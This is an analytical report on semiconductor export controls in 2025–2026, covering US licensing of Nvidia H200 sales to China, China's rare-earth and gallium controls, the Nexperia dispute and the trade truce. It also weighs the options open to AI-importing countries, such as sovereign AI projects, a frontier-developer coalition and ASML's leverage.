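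The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the new policy into force in January. Its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) sets three conditions for case-by-case review: the exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, the Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said the sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The government's share rose to 25 per cent, this time as an import tariff. According to Technopolis News, Nvidia had to route the chips through the United States so that officials could collect it.

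In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published normally confidential licensing records. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), they show requests to sell 3.4 million chips to China and approvals for more than 879,000, or about 26 per cent. The committee adds that some of the buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and that Nvidia asked to use intermediaries that may be fronts for smugglers.

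EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) breaks down the approvals by company. Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, 43,000 to Baidu and 4,000 to the carmaker BYD. AMD could sell another 75,000 each to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent, bringing each group's total to 150,000.

Far fewer chips arrived. On 11 May 2026 BIS still listed all the approved transactions as "Approved, not shipped". In July Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but were "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). By then BIS had also cleared three more firms, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Beijing wanted companies to keep most of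 the hardware outside the mainland to protect demand for Chinese chips, and allowed them to send it to Hong Kong, according to a Financial Times account cited in Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

Deliveries then rose. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips, roughly a tenth of the number BIS had approved for Nvidia and AMD together.

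On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned five days earlier, said Nvidia had stopped these shipments and left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. The day before, BIS had issued its rule on remote access, which restricted foreign data centres that served Chinese companies. Beijing wanted those companies to put their H200s abroad, so the two governments' demands may have become hard to satisfy together. Nvidia also had its own reasons for caution. The company set up a board committee on export controls and national security the same day, and its new chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace" (quoted in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

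### Who gains from sales to China

Critics of the H200 policy object that chips sold to China add to its computing power. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House hearing in January that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that other witnesses agreed about the danger but did not expect China to overtake the United States soon.

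The smuggling estimate that Feith cites can be used to gauge the gain. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, the total was about 2 million. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so the chips that Nvidia sold in the quarter to October would add 4 to 5 per cent to that total, and all 879,000 approved chips would add about 44 per cent. These figures are rough because the smuggling estimate has a wide range, and they leave out the H200's larger and faster memory.

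Supporters can reply that sales were small and that American companies already use better chips. This is a fair defence of the outcome but not of the policy, because BIS had approved about ten times as many chips as Nvidia seems to have sold in its best quarter. Beijing's reluctance limited sales more than American licensing did.

The condition about American customers is also hard to meet. An H200 needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the two inputs that limited AI chip production in 2025. Nvidia could meet the condition by selling chips it had already made, but while these inputs remain scarce, making more chips for China would leave less of them for American orders.

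Nvidia probably does not need Chinese revenue to pay for research. Licensed sales to China made up about 2 per cent of its $115.8 billion revenue for the quarter. In the same period it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, nearly twelve times as much as those sales brought in. A fully open Chinese market would matter more. At the prices assumed above, the 3.4 million chips in the licence requests would be worth $85 billion to $102 billion, though AMD would receive part of that. Even so, Nvidia returns enough cash to shareholders that it can pay for more research without these sales.

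Nvidia has a commercial interest in arguing for exports. The US government has a financial interest too, because a 25 per cent tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would yield $600 million. These interests are a reason to check their claims rather than to dismiss them. Leicht, who does not sell chips, also supports exports to third countries, and the point about software holds regardless of who makes it. But neither does much to support exports to China, whose government is trying to prevent the dependence that Lutnick hoped for.

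### Exports as leverage

G42's break with its Chinese partners is the clearest success for leverage, the third of Winter-Levy's strategies. The company wanted American chips and partnerships that no Chinese supplier could match, and American officials asked for a specific concession they could verify. In the terms of Clayton and colleagues' model, access was worth far more to G42 than its best alternative, so Washington could demand a lot.

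What the United States gained by letting China buy the H200, apart from the tariff, is less clear. Reuters describes the sales as part of a licensing agreement that Washington and Beijing negotiated. China also suspended a new licensing regime for rare earths after talks between Trump and Xi, but nobody has shown that it did so in exchange for chips. If it did, China was using its own leverage as much as the United States was.

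A president can use chip exports as a bargaining tool only if the law allows them. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made this argument against Mast's House bill on chip exports. ArcaMax reports that he endorsed a post saying the bill would weaken Trump's ability to position the United States against China. Mast's committee nevertheless approved it 42 to 2. Mast told colleagues that the bill concerned "the future of military warfare", Roll Call (2026) reports. A legal ban makes a refusal to sell more credible, but it also prevents a negotiator from offering chips in exchange for a concession.

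Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) criticises the Biden administration for trying to restrict chips and the Trump administration for trying to bargain with them. It argues that chips are no longer a dependable chokepoint because smugglers get around the controls and developers such as China's DeepSeek have made competitive models with less computing power. Countries can also gain more from using AI widely than from having the largest model, and many useful applications run on small models.

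All of this gives the buyer a better alternative and so reduces what the seller can ask for. But the argument goes too far in concluding that any single point of control will be circumvented. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources, and a developer with a more efficient method can still do more with more chips. Requests for 3.4 million chips suggest that American suppliers, at least, expected strong Chinese demand.

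Chatham House would add limits on training compute, checks on cloud customers and restrictions on who can use advanced models, all coordinated with allies. The November rule on remote access has since introduced a version of the cloud checks. These measures would make evasion harder, but they broaden the existing approach more than they replace it, because most of them still depend on control over computing power.

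The criticism of American inconsistency is stronger. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Washington restricted the H20, abandoned the Diffusion Rule, allowed the H20 again for a fee and then took steps to allow sales of a much better chip, while Congress worked on tighter controls. Chatham House points out that companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan have to plan around these changes. Frequent reversals also weaken American leverage, because a buyer has little reason to make a lasting concession for access that the next policy may end.

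### Selling to wary buyers

Export promotion can increase the distrust it has to overcome. The United States wants customers to depend on its technology before China can offer an alternative, and foreign governments can read this in official documents. Leicht thinks contracts that forbid buyers to use Chinese technology, as in the UAE deal, may be necessary when Washington does not trust the buyer, but warns that they could offend allies. Tying AI purchases to tariffs or military support could backfire in the same way. Leicht fears that officials will resort to such pressure if they lack the money and staff to make better offers. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models has since given buyers another reason to worry.

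New Lines Institute adds that the programme assumes countries must choose between American and Chinese technology, when many prefer to combine them. China can reach such countries without selling them data centres, because anyone can download its open-weight models. An American package that does not accommodate these models may lose to one that does, or to a plan for national self-sufficiency.

Leicht proposes giving buyers real freedom within an American system. They might, for example, take control of older chips after a few years or run open-weight models of their choice on American hardware. Leicht hopes these would be American models, which requires American developers to keep releasing good ones. The United States would lose little by letting buyers in the UAE choose their models, since developers there already build on Qwen, and doing so would let American firms keep selling the chips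 and data centres that are hardest for a customer to replace.

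## China's case for self-reliance and controls of its own

China is the wariest buyer. In March 2023 its leader, Xi Jinping, accused Western countries led by the United States of containing, encircling and suppressing China, and Chinese officials describe the chip controls as part of that effort. They conclude that China should make the technology it needs at home. They also want other countries to depend on China, so that anyone who cuts off its supplies also suffers.

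Xi set out both aims in a speech in April 2020, which the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* published later that year. He called for domestic supply chains that would keep working in a crisis. He also wanted foreign supply chains to rely more heavily on China, to deter other countries from cutting off its supplies. The speech came two and a half years before the first general American rule on AI chips, so that rule did not cause the policy, but it gave Chinese officials a strong argument for speeding it up.

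By then Beijing had already seen how quickly a cutoff of American supplies could halt a large company's operations. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, for seven years. ZTE had broken American sanctions on Iran and North Korea and then misled officials about it. It stopped its main operations within a month of the ban, and recovered because President Trump agreed to lift the ban in return for a $1 billion fine and new management.

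Chinese ministries have made much the same complaints ever since. When BIS issued its rule on remote access in November 2026, the foreign ministry called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports. "Long-arm jurisdiction" is China's term for American law that binds companies outside the United States. A month earlier, the Commerce Ministry had protested an American order for federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. It accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" to suppress Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

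State media are good evidence only of what Beijing argues, but American officials have supplied some support for the charge of containment. Sullivan aimed to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, a goal with no end point at which a Chinese firm could expect to buy freely. American officials answer that they restrict only technology with serious military uses. That claim was easier to defend in 2022 than in November 2026, when BIS extended its controls to Chinese companies that rent large numbers of AI chips in countries such as Malaysia.

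### Paying for Chinese chips

The Chinese government spends heavily on self-reliance. Its main chip fund, the Big Fund, raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, a total of about $95 billion. It mostly buys stakes in chipmakers and their suppliers. The results have been uneven. Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group that had borrowed heavily to expand, defaulted on its bonds in 2020, and investigators detained several of the Big Fund's managers on suspicion of corruption in 2022.

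The government also steers demand. Since January 2026, public buyers have had to take 20 per cent off the price of Chinese-made goods when they compare them with imports. Suppose a Chinese server system costs 110 million yuan and an imported one costs 100 million:

110 × 0.8 = 88

With the 20% reduction, the Chinese bid of 110 million counts as 88 million and beats the rival bid of 100 million on price. Any Chinese bid below 125 million would also win, because 125 × 0.8 = 100. The buyer pays the full price, so the rule works as a subsidy that doesn't appear in any industrial budget.

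Officials have gone further on AI chips, mostly through unpublished instructions. In the summer of 2025 the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which the company denied, and officials pressed firms to justify buying the chip. In September the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Reuters reported two months later that new state-funded data centres could use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign ones.

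Beijing is less strict about the more powerful H200. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes a system in which officials decide on each import and companies must keep most of the chips outside the mainland. In early November 2026, *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (CNews, 2026) reported that hundreds of thousands of H200s were stuck in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. That number looks too high, because Nvidia's revenue from licensed sales to China in the quarter to October would correspond to fewer than 100,000 chips. The two accounts agree about the policy, however.

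This policy makes Chinese AI companies worse off in the short run, since they must run their best chips abroad or use slower ones at home, but it brings orders to Huawei and its domestic rivals. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers*, reported in July that Chinese companies were moving more of their AI chip spending to Chinese suppliers. In Clayton and colleagues' model, Beijing is accepting this short-run loss to raise the value of its fallback and so reduce what Washington can demand for access to American chips.

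### A control system modelled on the American one

China used to regulate exports of nuclear, chemical and missile goods under separate rules. The Export Control Law, which took effect on 1 December 2020, brought these rules together and gave the Commerce Ministry powers much like those of BIS. The ministry can control goods, technology and services, refuse a licence because of the buyer or the use, and pursue foreigners who break the rules. The law also allows China to retaliate against a country that abuses export controls to harm it.

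Over the next five years the ministry created counterparts to most of the American instruments described earlier.

| American instrument | Chinese counterpart |
|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act, 2018 | Export Control Law, 2020 |
| Entity List | Control list of foreign companies, including 16 American ones added in April 2025 |
| Rule on subsidiaries of listed companies, September 2025 | Refusal in principle for firms at least half-owned by listed ones, October 2025 |
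| *De minimis* rule, usually 25 per cent | Licence for certain foreign products with 0.1 per cent of Chinese rare earths by value, October 2025 |
| Foreign direct product rule | Licence for certain foreign products made with Chinese rare-earth technology, October 2025 |
| Limits on Americans' work for advanced Chinese chip plants | Limits on Chinese citizens' work for foreign rare-earth plants, October 2025 |

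China's commerce ministry began with gallium and germanium, announcing an export licence requirement on 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its controls on lithography machines. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal in August, the first month under the new rule, and shipments resumed as officials approved applications. The requirement applied to every destination, so it delayed orders from Germany and Japan as well as the United States.

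In December 2024, China's Ministry of Commerce said it would in principle refuse all licences to export gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, such as industrial diamonds, to the United States, the only country the ban named. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) points out that the ban came a day after Washington announced new controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The ministry also threatened legal action against anyone, in any country, who passed these Chinese goods on to American buyers. Beijing calls this kind of rule "long-arm jurisdiction" when Washington uses it. The threat does not seem to have stopped gallium from reaching American buyers through third countries in 2025.

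In April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, the ministry began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that these licences are still required. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep their strength at high temperatures. Toolmakers use a third, yttrium, to coat the inside of etching machines. The controls therefore affect the equipment that makes AI chips, even though the chips contain hardly any rare earths.

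The rules of 9 October 2025 added five more rare earths and, for the first time, claimed authority over some goods made abroad. As the law firm Pillsbury explains, companies outside mainland China would have needed a Chinese licence to ship covered products, such as certain magnets and semiconductor materials, from one foreign country to another. The content test was:

value of listed Chinese rare-earth material / value of foreign product ≥ 0.1%

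Suppose a Japanese firm makes a listed magnet worth $50 that contains 40 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium. The share is 0.40 / 50 = 0.8 per cent, eight times the 0.1 per cent threshold, so the firm would need Beijing's permission to sell the magnet to a customer in the Netherlands. To avoid needing permission, it would have to keep the Chinese material below 5 cents. Under the usual American *de minimis* rule, a $50 product can contain up to $12.50 of controlled American parts. But BIS has set the limit at zero for some goods, so the Chinese ministry was following an American precedent even in setting such a low threshold.

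A magnet maker that used no Chinese material could still need a licence if it used Chinese rare-earth technology. The ministry also planned to decide case by case whether to allow exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or finer, making memory chips with 256 or more layers, or developing AI with potential military uses. This would have given Beijing some influence over TSMC and Samsung.

Most of the provisions on foreign-made goods were due to take effect on 1 December 2025. But the ministry suspended six of its October notices on 7 November, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits “Pause” on Rare-Earth Export Controls*, so nobody has tested whether Chinese inspectors could trace a few cents' worth of dysprosium through foreign factories.

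### What China's leverage achieved in 2025

The April licences hurt foreign manufacturers within weeks. China's exports of rare-earth magnets in May 2025 were 74 per cent lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week because it was short of magnets. Washington responded by restricting sales of chip-design software to China. The two governments then reached a deal in which China agreed in June to approve rare-earth exports faster, and the United States lifted the software restrictions in early July. Lutnick said the return of Nvidia's H20 to the Chinese market was also part of the agreement over magnets.

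After the October rules, Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. He met Xi in South Korea on 30 October, and China then suspended the October rules and the gallium ban. The United States dropped the threatened tariff, halved an existing 20 per cent tariff linked to the drug fentanyl and suspended its rule on subsidiaries of listed companies. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) credits the mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down.

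China got some recent American measures reversed but had much less success with older controls. The chip rules of 2022 and 2023, Huawei's place on the Entity List and the Dutch controls on lithography all stayed in place after the talks. China also had to give up its own newest restrictions to get some of the newest American ones removed. Each government could have gained by announcing measures partly to trade them away, so it is hard to say how much either one won.

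### Nexperia and the cheap part

A dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia that same autumn showed how a supply cutoff can stop production at uninvolved companies. Nexperia is based in the Netherlands and makes simple components such as diodes and transistors, many of which cost a few cents. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, has been on the American Entity List since December 2024, and the rule on subsidiaries would have extended the list's restrictions to Nexperia.

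On 30 September 2025, a day after BIS issued that rule, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of Nexperia's major decisions because it feared that Europe would lose the company's technology and production. A Dutch court also suspended the company's Chinese chief executive. On 4 October, China's Commerce Ministry barred Nexperia's operations in China from exporting their products. About 70 per cent of the chips the company makes in Europe go to China for packaging, so most of its output could no longer reach foreign customers.

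Such parts add little to the cost of a car. If a $30,000 car contains 500 of them at 3 cents each, they come to $15, or 0.05 per cent of the price. A tenfold price increase would add $135. But a carmaker must test a substitute before using it, which can take months, and it cannot sell a car with missing parts. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico in late October and cut output in the United States and Canada.

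China began exempting exports for civilian use after the Trump–Xi meeting, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. Nexperia's European and Chinese halves kept fighting over money and wafers. Beijing's export ban was the immediate cause of the shortage, though the Dutch and American governments had both acted first. A review of suppliers by nationality would probably have missed the danger, because it would have listed Nexperia as a Dutch company with factories in Germany and Britain. The vulnerable points were its ownership and the last step of its production. AI servers also use cheap diodes and transistors, so their makers would be wise to check who packages them.

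### A truce that lasts two months at a time

The 2025 truce was to last a year. On 9 November 2026, China extended most of its side of the truce by two months, and Washington extended the suspension of its rule on subsidiaries for the same period (Ma, 2026, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*). On 24 November, the ministry also extended the suspension of the gallium ban.

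The Straits Times says that second extension brings the gallium suspension into line with measures that expire on 10 January. But the Commerce Ministry's notice gives the extension period as 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027, two months from the original expiry date.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese rules of October 2025 on rare earths and foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
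| American rule on subsidiaries of listed companies | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | In force |
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to American military users | In force |

CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export control advice, points out that Chinese exporters still need a licence for gallium and each of the other materials covered by the suspended ban. Officials can therefore slow deliveries without ending the truce.

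Both sides have added restrictions despite the truce. In June 2026 the Pentagon labelled leading Chinese technology firms as linked to the military. China responded by putting ten American companies on its control list and barring 46 from government procurement, according to Seth (2026), in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0*. The ten include MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, two of the companies trying to build an American alternative to Chinese supply. China now prohibits anyone, in any country, from supplying the ten with Chinese dual-use goods.

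The day after the US remote-access rule of 16 November, China's Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed. The ministry promised countermeasures if Washington went ahead, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. Beijing could have retaliated by letting the gallium suspension expire eleven days later, but the ministry renewed it several days early.

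Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, told The Straits Times that China was "having some patience" while American agencies worked out what they wanted, but had "many options" if those agencies harmed Chinese companies. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce and retained "a re-escalation switch". Xi also has his own reasons to want calm, as he is preparing for a party congress in 2027 and was due to meet Trump again in December 2026. Trump had just persuaded Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang as chief executive. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called this a "huge victory" for the Chinese because it showed that Trump believes in exporting technology to China, whatever others in Washington want.

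Beijing's patience may also reflect uncertainty about what the rule will do. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected rented foreign data centres to provide almost a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, so China has a great deal to lose if BIS enforces the rule strictly. But existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences, and the gallium suspension ends three weeks earlier, so Beijing will have to decide whether to renew the suspension before it has seen the rule's full effect.

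### Whether buyers leave

Mineral controls also give foreign buyers a reason to find other suppliers, and each buyer that succeeds reduces China's leverage. Japan has been trying the longest. In 2010, during a dispute over a Chinese fishing boat, Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months. A Japanese state agency and the trading company Sojitz then put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian miner that refines its ore in Malaysia. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90 to about 60 per cent, but this took roughly a decade, and Japan still depends mainly on China.

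American buyers fared worse. Molycorp reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California while prices were high and went bankrupt in 2015 after they fell. MP Materials now runs the mine with much more government help. In July 2025 the Pentagon guaranteed it at least $110 a kilogram for ten years for neodymium and praseodymium, the main rare earths in magnets. If the market price is $60, the government pays the other $50, so Chinese producers cannot bankrupt the company simply by selling cheaply. MP Materials also agreed to raise its capacity to 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year. The United States bought about 7,300 tonnes directly from China in 2024, though it imports many more inside finished goods.

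China's dominance of gallium supply is probably easier to end. In October 2025 the American, Australian and Japanese governments backed a plan by the aluminium company Alcoa to recover up to 100 tonnes of gallium a year at an alumina refinery in Western Australia, about five times annual US consumption. If the plant works as planned, another Chinese ban would still raise prices but would no longer threaten to leave American users without supply.

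Heavy rare earths such as dysprosium will take longer. Lynas produced its first separated dysprosium in Malaysia in May 2025, becoming the only commercial producer outside China, but its output is small compared with China's. Across the main energy minerals, the International Energy Agency found that the top three refining countries' average share rose from 82 per cent in 2020 to 86 per cent in 2024. It expected the share to fall only to its 2020 level by 2035. These figures predate most of the projects that governments have backed since the 2025 controls, but a refinery takes years to build and staff.

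Chinese officials have tried to slow these competitors down. Under the suspended October rules, Chinese engineers would need permission to help foreign rare-earth plants, and the listing of MP Materials denies the company Chinese dual-use goods. Both measures make a new refinery more expensive to build. They also strengthen its owners' case for price guarantees, because they make it harder for a government to argue that Chinese supply is safe.

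## What countries that import AI can do

China can respond to American export controls with its own chip industry and mineral controls. Most other countries import nearly all their AI and have much less to retaliate with. In June 2026, even American allies lost access to Anthropic's best models for nearly three weeks because Washington issued an order for domestic reasons. A government that wants to be less exposed can help build a frontier AI developer outside the United States and China, bargain for guaranteed access, spread and limit its dependence, or align with one power and accept its terms. Many governments are already paying for "sovereign AI" and would say this is a start.

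### What "sovereign" projects buy

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of AI projects that governments back with public money for stated strategic reasons. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, updated in August 2026, lists 184 of them. About 59 per cent are infrastructure, such as data centres, and 32 per cent are models. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that the projects span 67 countries, up from 16 in 2023, but 40 per cent of these countries have only one project. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment, though that total includes both announced investment and money already spent.

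About 63 per cent of the projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one, so roughly half of all projects involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that a country that builds data centres to escape American clouds only becomes dependent on another layer of American technology. The partner count probably understates this dependence. The index lists only South Korean partners for A.X K1, a large South Korean model, but SK Telecom trained it on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200s.

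CNAS is right that the dependence remains, but moving it to another layer can still make a country safer, because a supplier can cut off some layers much faster than others. An American company can switch off a model it hosts within hours. SK Telecom bought its H200s, so an export ban would block new chips but leave it the ones it has. If a data centre replaces a fifth of its chips each year, it would still have 80 per cent of them one year into a ban and 60 per cent after two. Open-weight models are safer still, because the developer cannot switch off downloaded copies. Meta's Llama, one such model, underlies 14 of the 25 model projects that disclose a base model.

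A country's control over its AI computing depends as much on who operates the hardware as on where it is located. Abu Dhabi's "sovereign AI cloud" has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, but Oracle operates it, so an order from the US government to Oracle could stop the service immediately. Owning the chips would also give less protection if future chips needed regular approval to keep working, as in Belfield's treaty proposal.

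Larger programmes have the same weakness. Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors, plans to train models for robots and factories on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). On 30 July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven AI "gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. The first should open around mid-2028. If all seven were built and each held 100,000 chips, as in an earlier plan for four or five sites, Europe would have to import 700,000 chips. SpaceXAI already has some 550,000 in one American cluster, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey.

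### Building a frontier developer

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) works out what it would take to compete with the leading American laboratories. A coalition of democracies would set up a company that works like those laboratories, and their treasuries would pay most of the cost, about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| AI chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to host regions, energy users and others who might object | 80 |
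| Staff | 65 |
| Supercomputers and rented chips until the data centres open | 25 |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| American coding agents | 3 |
| Sum of the items | 486–511 |

More than half the money pays for about 3 million Blackwell-class chips and 5 to 6 gigawatts of data centres, or $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, including the buildings. Woodward and Rogoyski put a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion. At that rate, the same capacity would cost $200 billion to $240 billion. Leicht allows more because the coalition would have little experience and would enter a crowded market. Some smaller items look generous. For example, 150 senior researchers paid $5 million to $8 million a year each would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years, less than half of the $10 billion staff budget. Leicht claims only that the estimate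 is the right order of magnitude.

The price is also rising. In a June interview with Reed (2026), Leicht expected it to increase by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, to $600 billion by December. The coalition's governments could borrow that much, but they would be competing with five American companies that, by Brookings' count, will probably spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone.

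The project makes sense only if the best models give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, the United States will not reliably share them, and no cheaper technical approach catches up. Leicht thinks the evidence increasingly suggests these conditions hold but remains unsure, and does not expect governments to pay for the project.

A cheaper option is a "fast follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the leaders, as France's Mistral has tried to do. Leicht argues that this solves nothing, because if Washington restricts access to the best models, second-best ones will not be enough, and if it doesn't, importing the best is cheaper. But this argument leaves out temporary cutoffs like the one in June. A hospital that loses its usual model for three weeks would benefit from a weaker one, although a downloaded open-weight model could fill the gap without a new national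 developer.

The coalition would also have to hold together under American pressure. Leicht thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia might join, but doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea reliably would, because they need American security guarantees. Members would commit most of their money at the start and forfeit their share of the company if they left.

The project's weakest point is its chip supply. Nvidia would need American permission to supply all 3 million chips, and a government that restricts its own companies' models on security grounds has little reason to help a foreign project build similar ones. Even permission might not be enough. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* points out that Nvidia and the big cloud companies have multi-year contracts with TSMC and the memory makers, which newcomers cannot quickly match. The project would also need American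 coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) until it had built its own.

Leicht proposes a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked the chips, the coalition would withhold raw materials, ASML's machines and, if East Asian countries had joined, memory chips. Nvidia depends on those supplies, so it would have a reason to lobby for the project in Washington.

The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, fears that such a large estimate will become a reason to do nothing. A coalition strong enough to protect the project could first use the same assets to demand access to American models. If that worked, its members would save $500 billion. If the coalition fell apart, they would learn this before spending the money, and if it held together but failed to win lasting access, it could still go ahead with the project. However, a failed threat could bring American retaliation and would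 encourage American firms to look for other suppliers.

### Bargaining with ASML and other assets

Importing countries have strengths they can trade for access to AI. Canada and Norway have energy, Germany has industrial data, and Britain has AI researchers. Chatham House advises governments to invest in one or two such strengths and exchange them for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. It also wants governments to be able to block foreign takeovers. It regards Google's purchase of the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, for over $500 million, as a major strategic loss for Britain.

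Importing countries can usefully offer electricity while new American power plants face long waits for a grid connection. A host country also has some leverage over a data centre built on its territory. That leverage is limited because the chips soon become outdated and their owner can install the next ones elsewhere.

ASML looks like the strongest asset any of these countries has, because nobody can make the most advanced chips without its machines. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan tested the company's value as an asset by interviewing former senior American and Dutch officials about their 2022–2024 talks on sales to China. At first sight the Dutch did well, because they agreed in January 2023 to restrict some deep ultraviolet machines but let ASML keep shipping them for another year. China's share of ASML's sales of immersion machines rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 45 per cent in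 2023.

The interviews suggest that ASML had little to do with this. The Dutch and American governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked licences after the Americans complained about the surge in sales. The Biden administration could have imposed the foreign direct product rule from the start, but held back mainly because it wanted to work with its allies. None of the former American officials interviewed mentioned a fear of Dutch retaliation.

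Former officials may play down how much a foreign government influenced them. The Dutch were also resisting an American demand, so the talks don't show what would happen if they made one of their own. But ASML's dependence on American technology is well documented. Its subsidiary Cymer builds the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego. If the Netherlands stopped exporting the machines, Washington could block exports of the light sources, and ASML could not finish any more machines. ASML also could not survive on sales in Europe, which made up less than 1 per cent of its revenue in 2025, according to *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels 2026).

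Dylan concludes that a chokepoint gives a country real leverage only if the other side has no easy substitute, would lose more than the country making the threat, and could not force that country to back down by retaliating elsewhere. American customers have no substitute for ASML, but a threat to cut them off would put the Netherlands' most valuable company at risk and could bring American pressure over trade, finance and defence.

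Two researchers at Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, are more hopeful, arguing that Europe has leverage because Washington needs Dutch cooperation to keep advanced machines out of China. Casteels replies that export control is a national power in the EU, so Washington can deal with the Dutch government alone. The MATCH Act, as introduced in April, would have given the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their controls before American rules applied to nearly everything ASML builds. The Netherlands nevertheless joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. It was unclear how much influence the Dutch had over the bill, according to Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance in key win* (2026).

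ASML has given the Netherlands some say in how export controls on the company's machines work. But it is unlikely to guarantee access to American AI for the Netherlands, let alone for the rest of Europe.

A coalition could threaten more and withstand more retaliation, but some of its best assets, such as South Korean memory and Japanese chipmaking machines, belong to the countries least likely to join. Brookings advises against using these supply-chain positions as threats because that would invite a confrontation. It also describes a draft US State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, which says that Pax Silica members cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. Japan, South Korea and the EU all belong to Pax Silica. Reuters could not establish whether Washington would send the letter, but its wording could cover a coalition unrelated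 to China.

### Managing dependence

Much of the advice to importing governments assumes that they will stay dependent and should limit the damage. Woodward and Rogoyski propose several layers of protection and give rough costs for most of them.

| Layer | Rough cost | Protects against | Does not protect against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access agreements between governments | No estimate | Sudden, unexplained withdrawal | A supplier that breaks its promise |
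| Domestic capacity to run models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of a model hosted abroad | A long ban on new chips |
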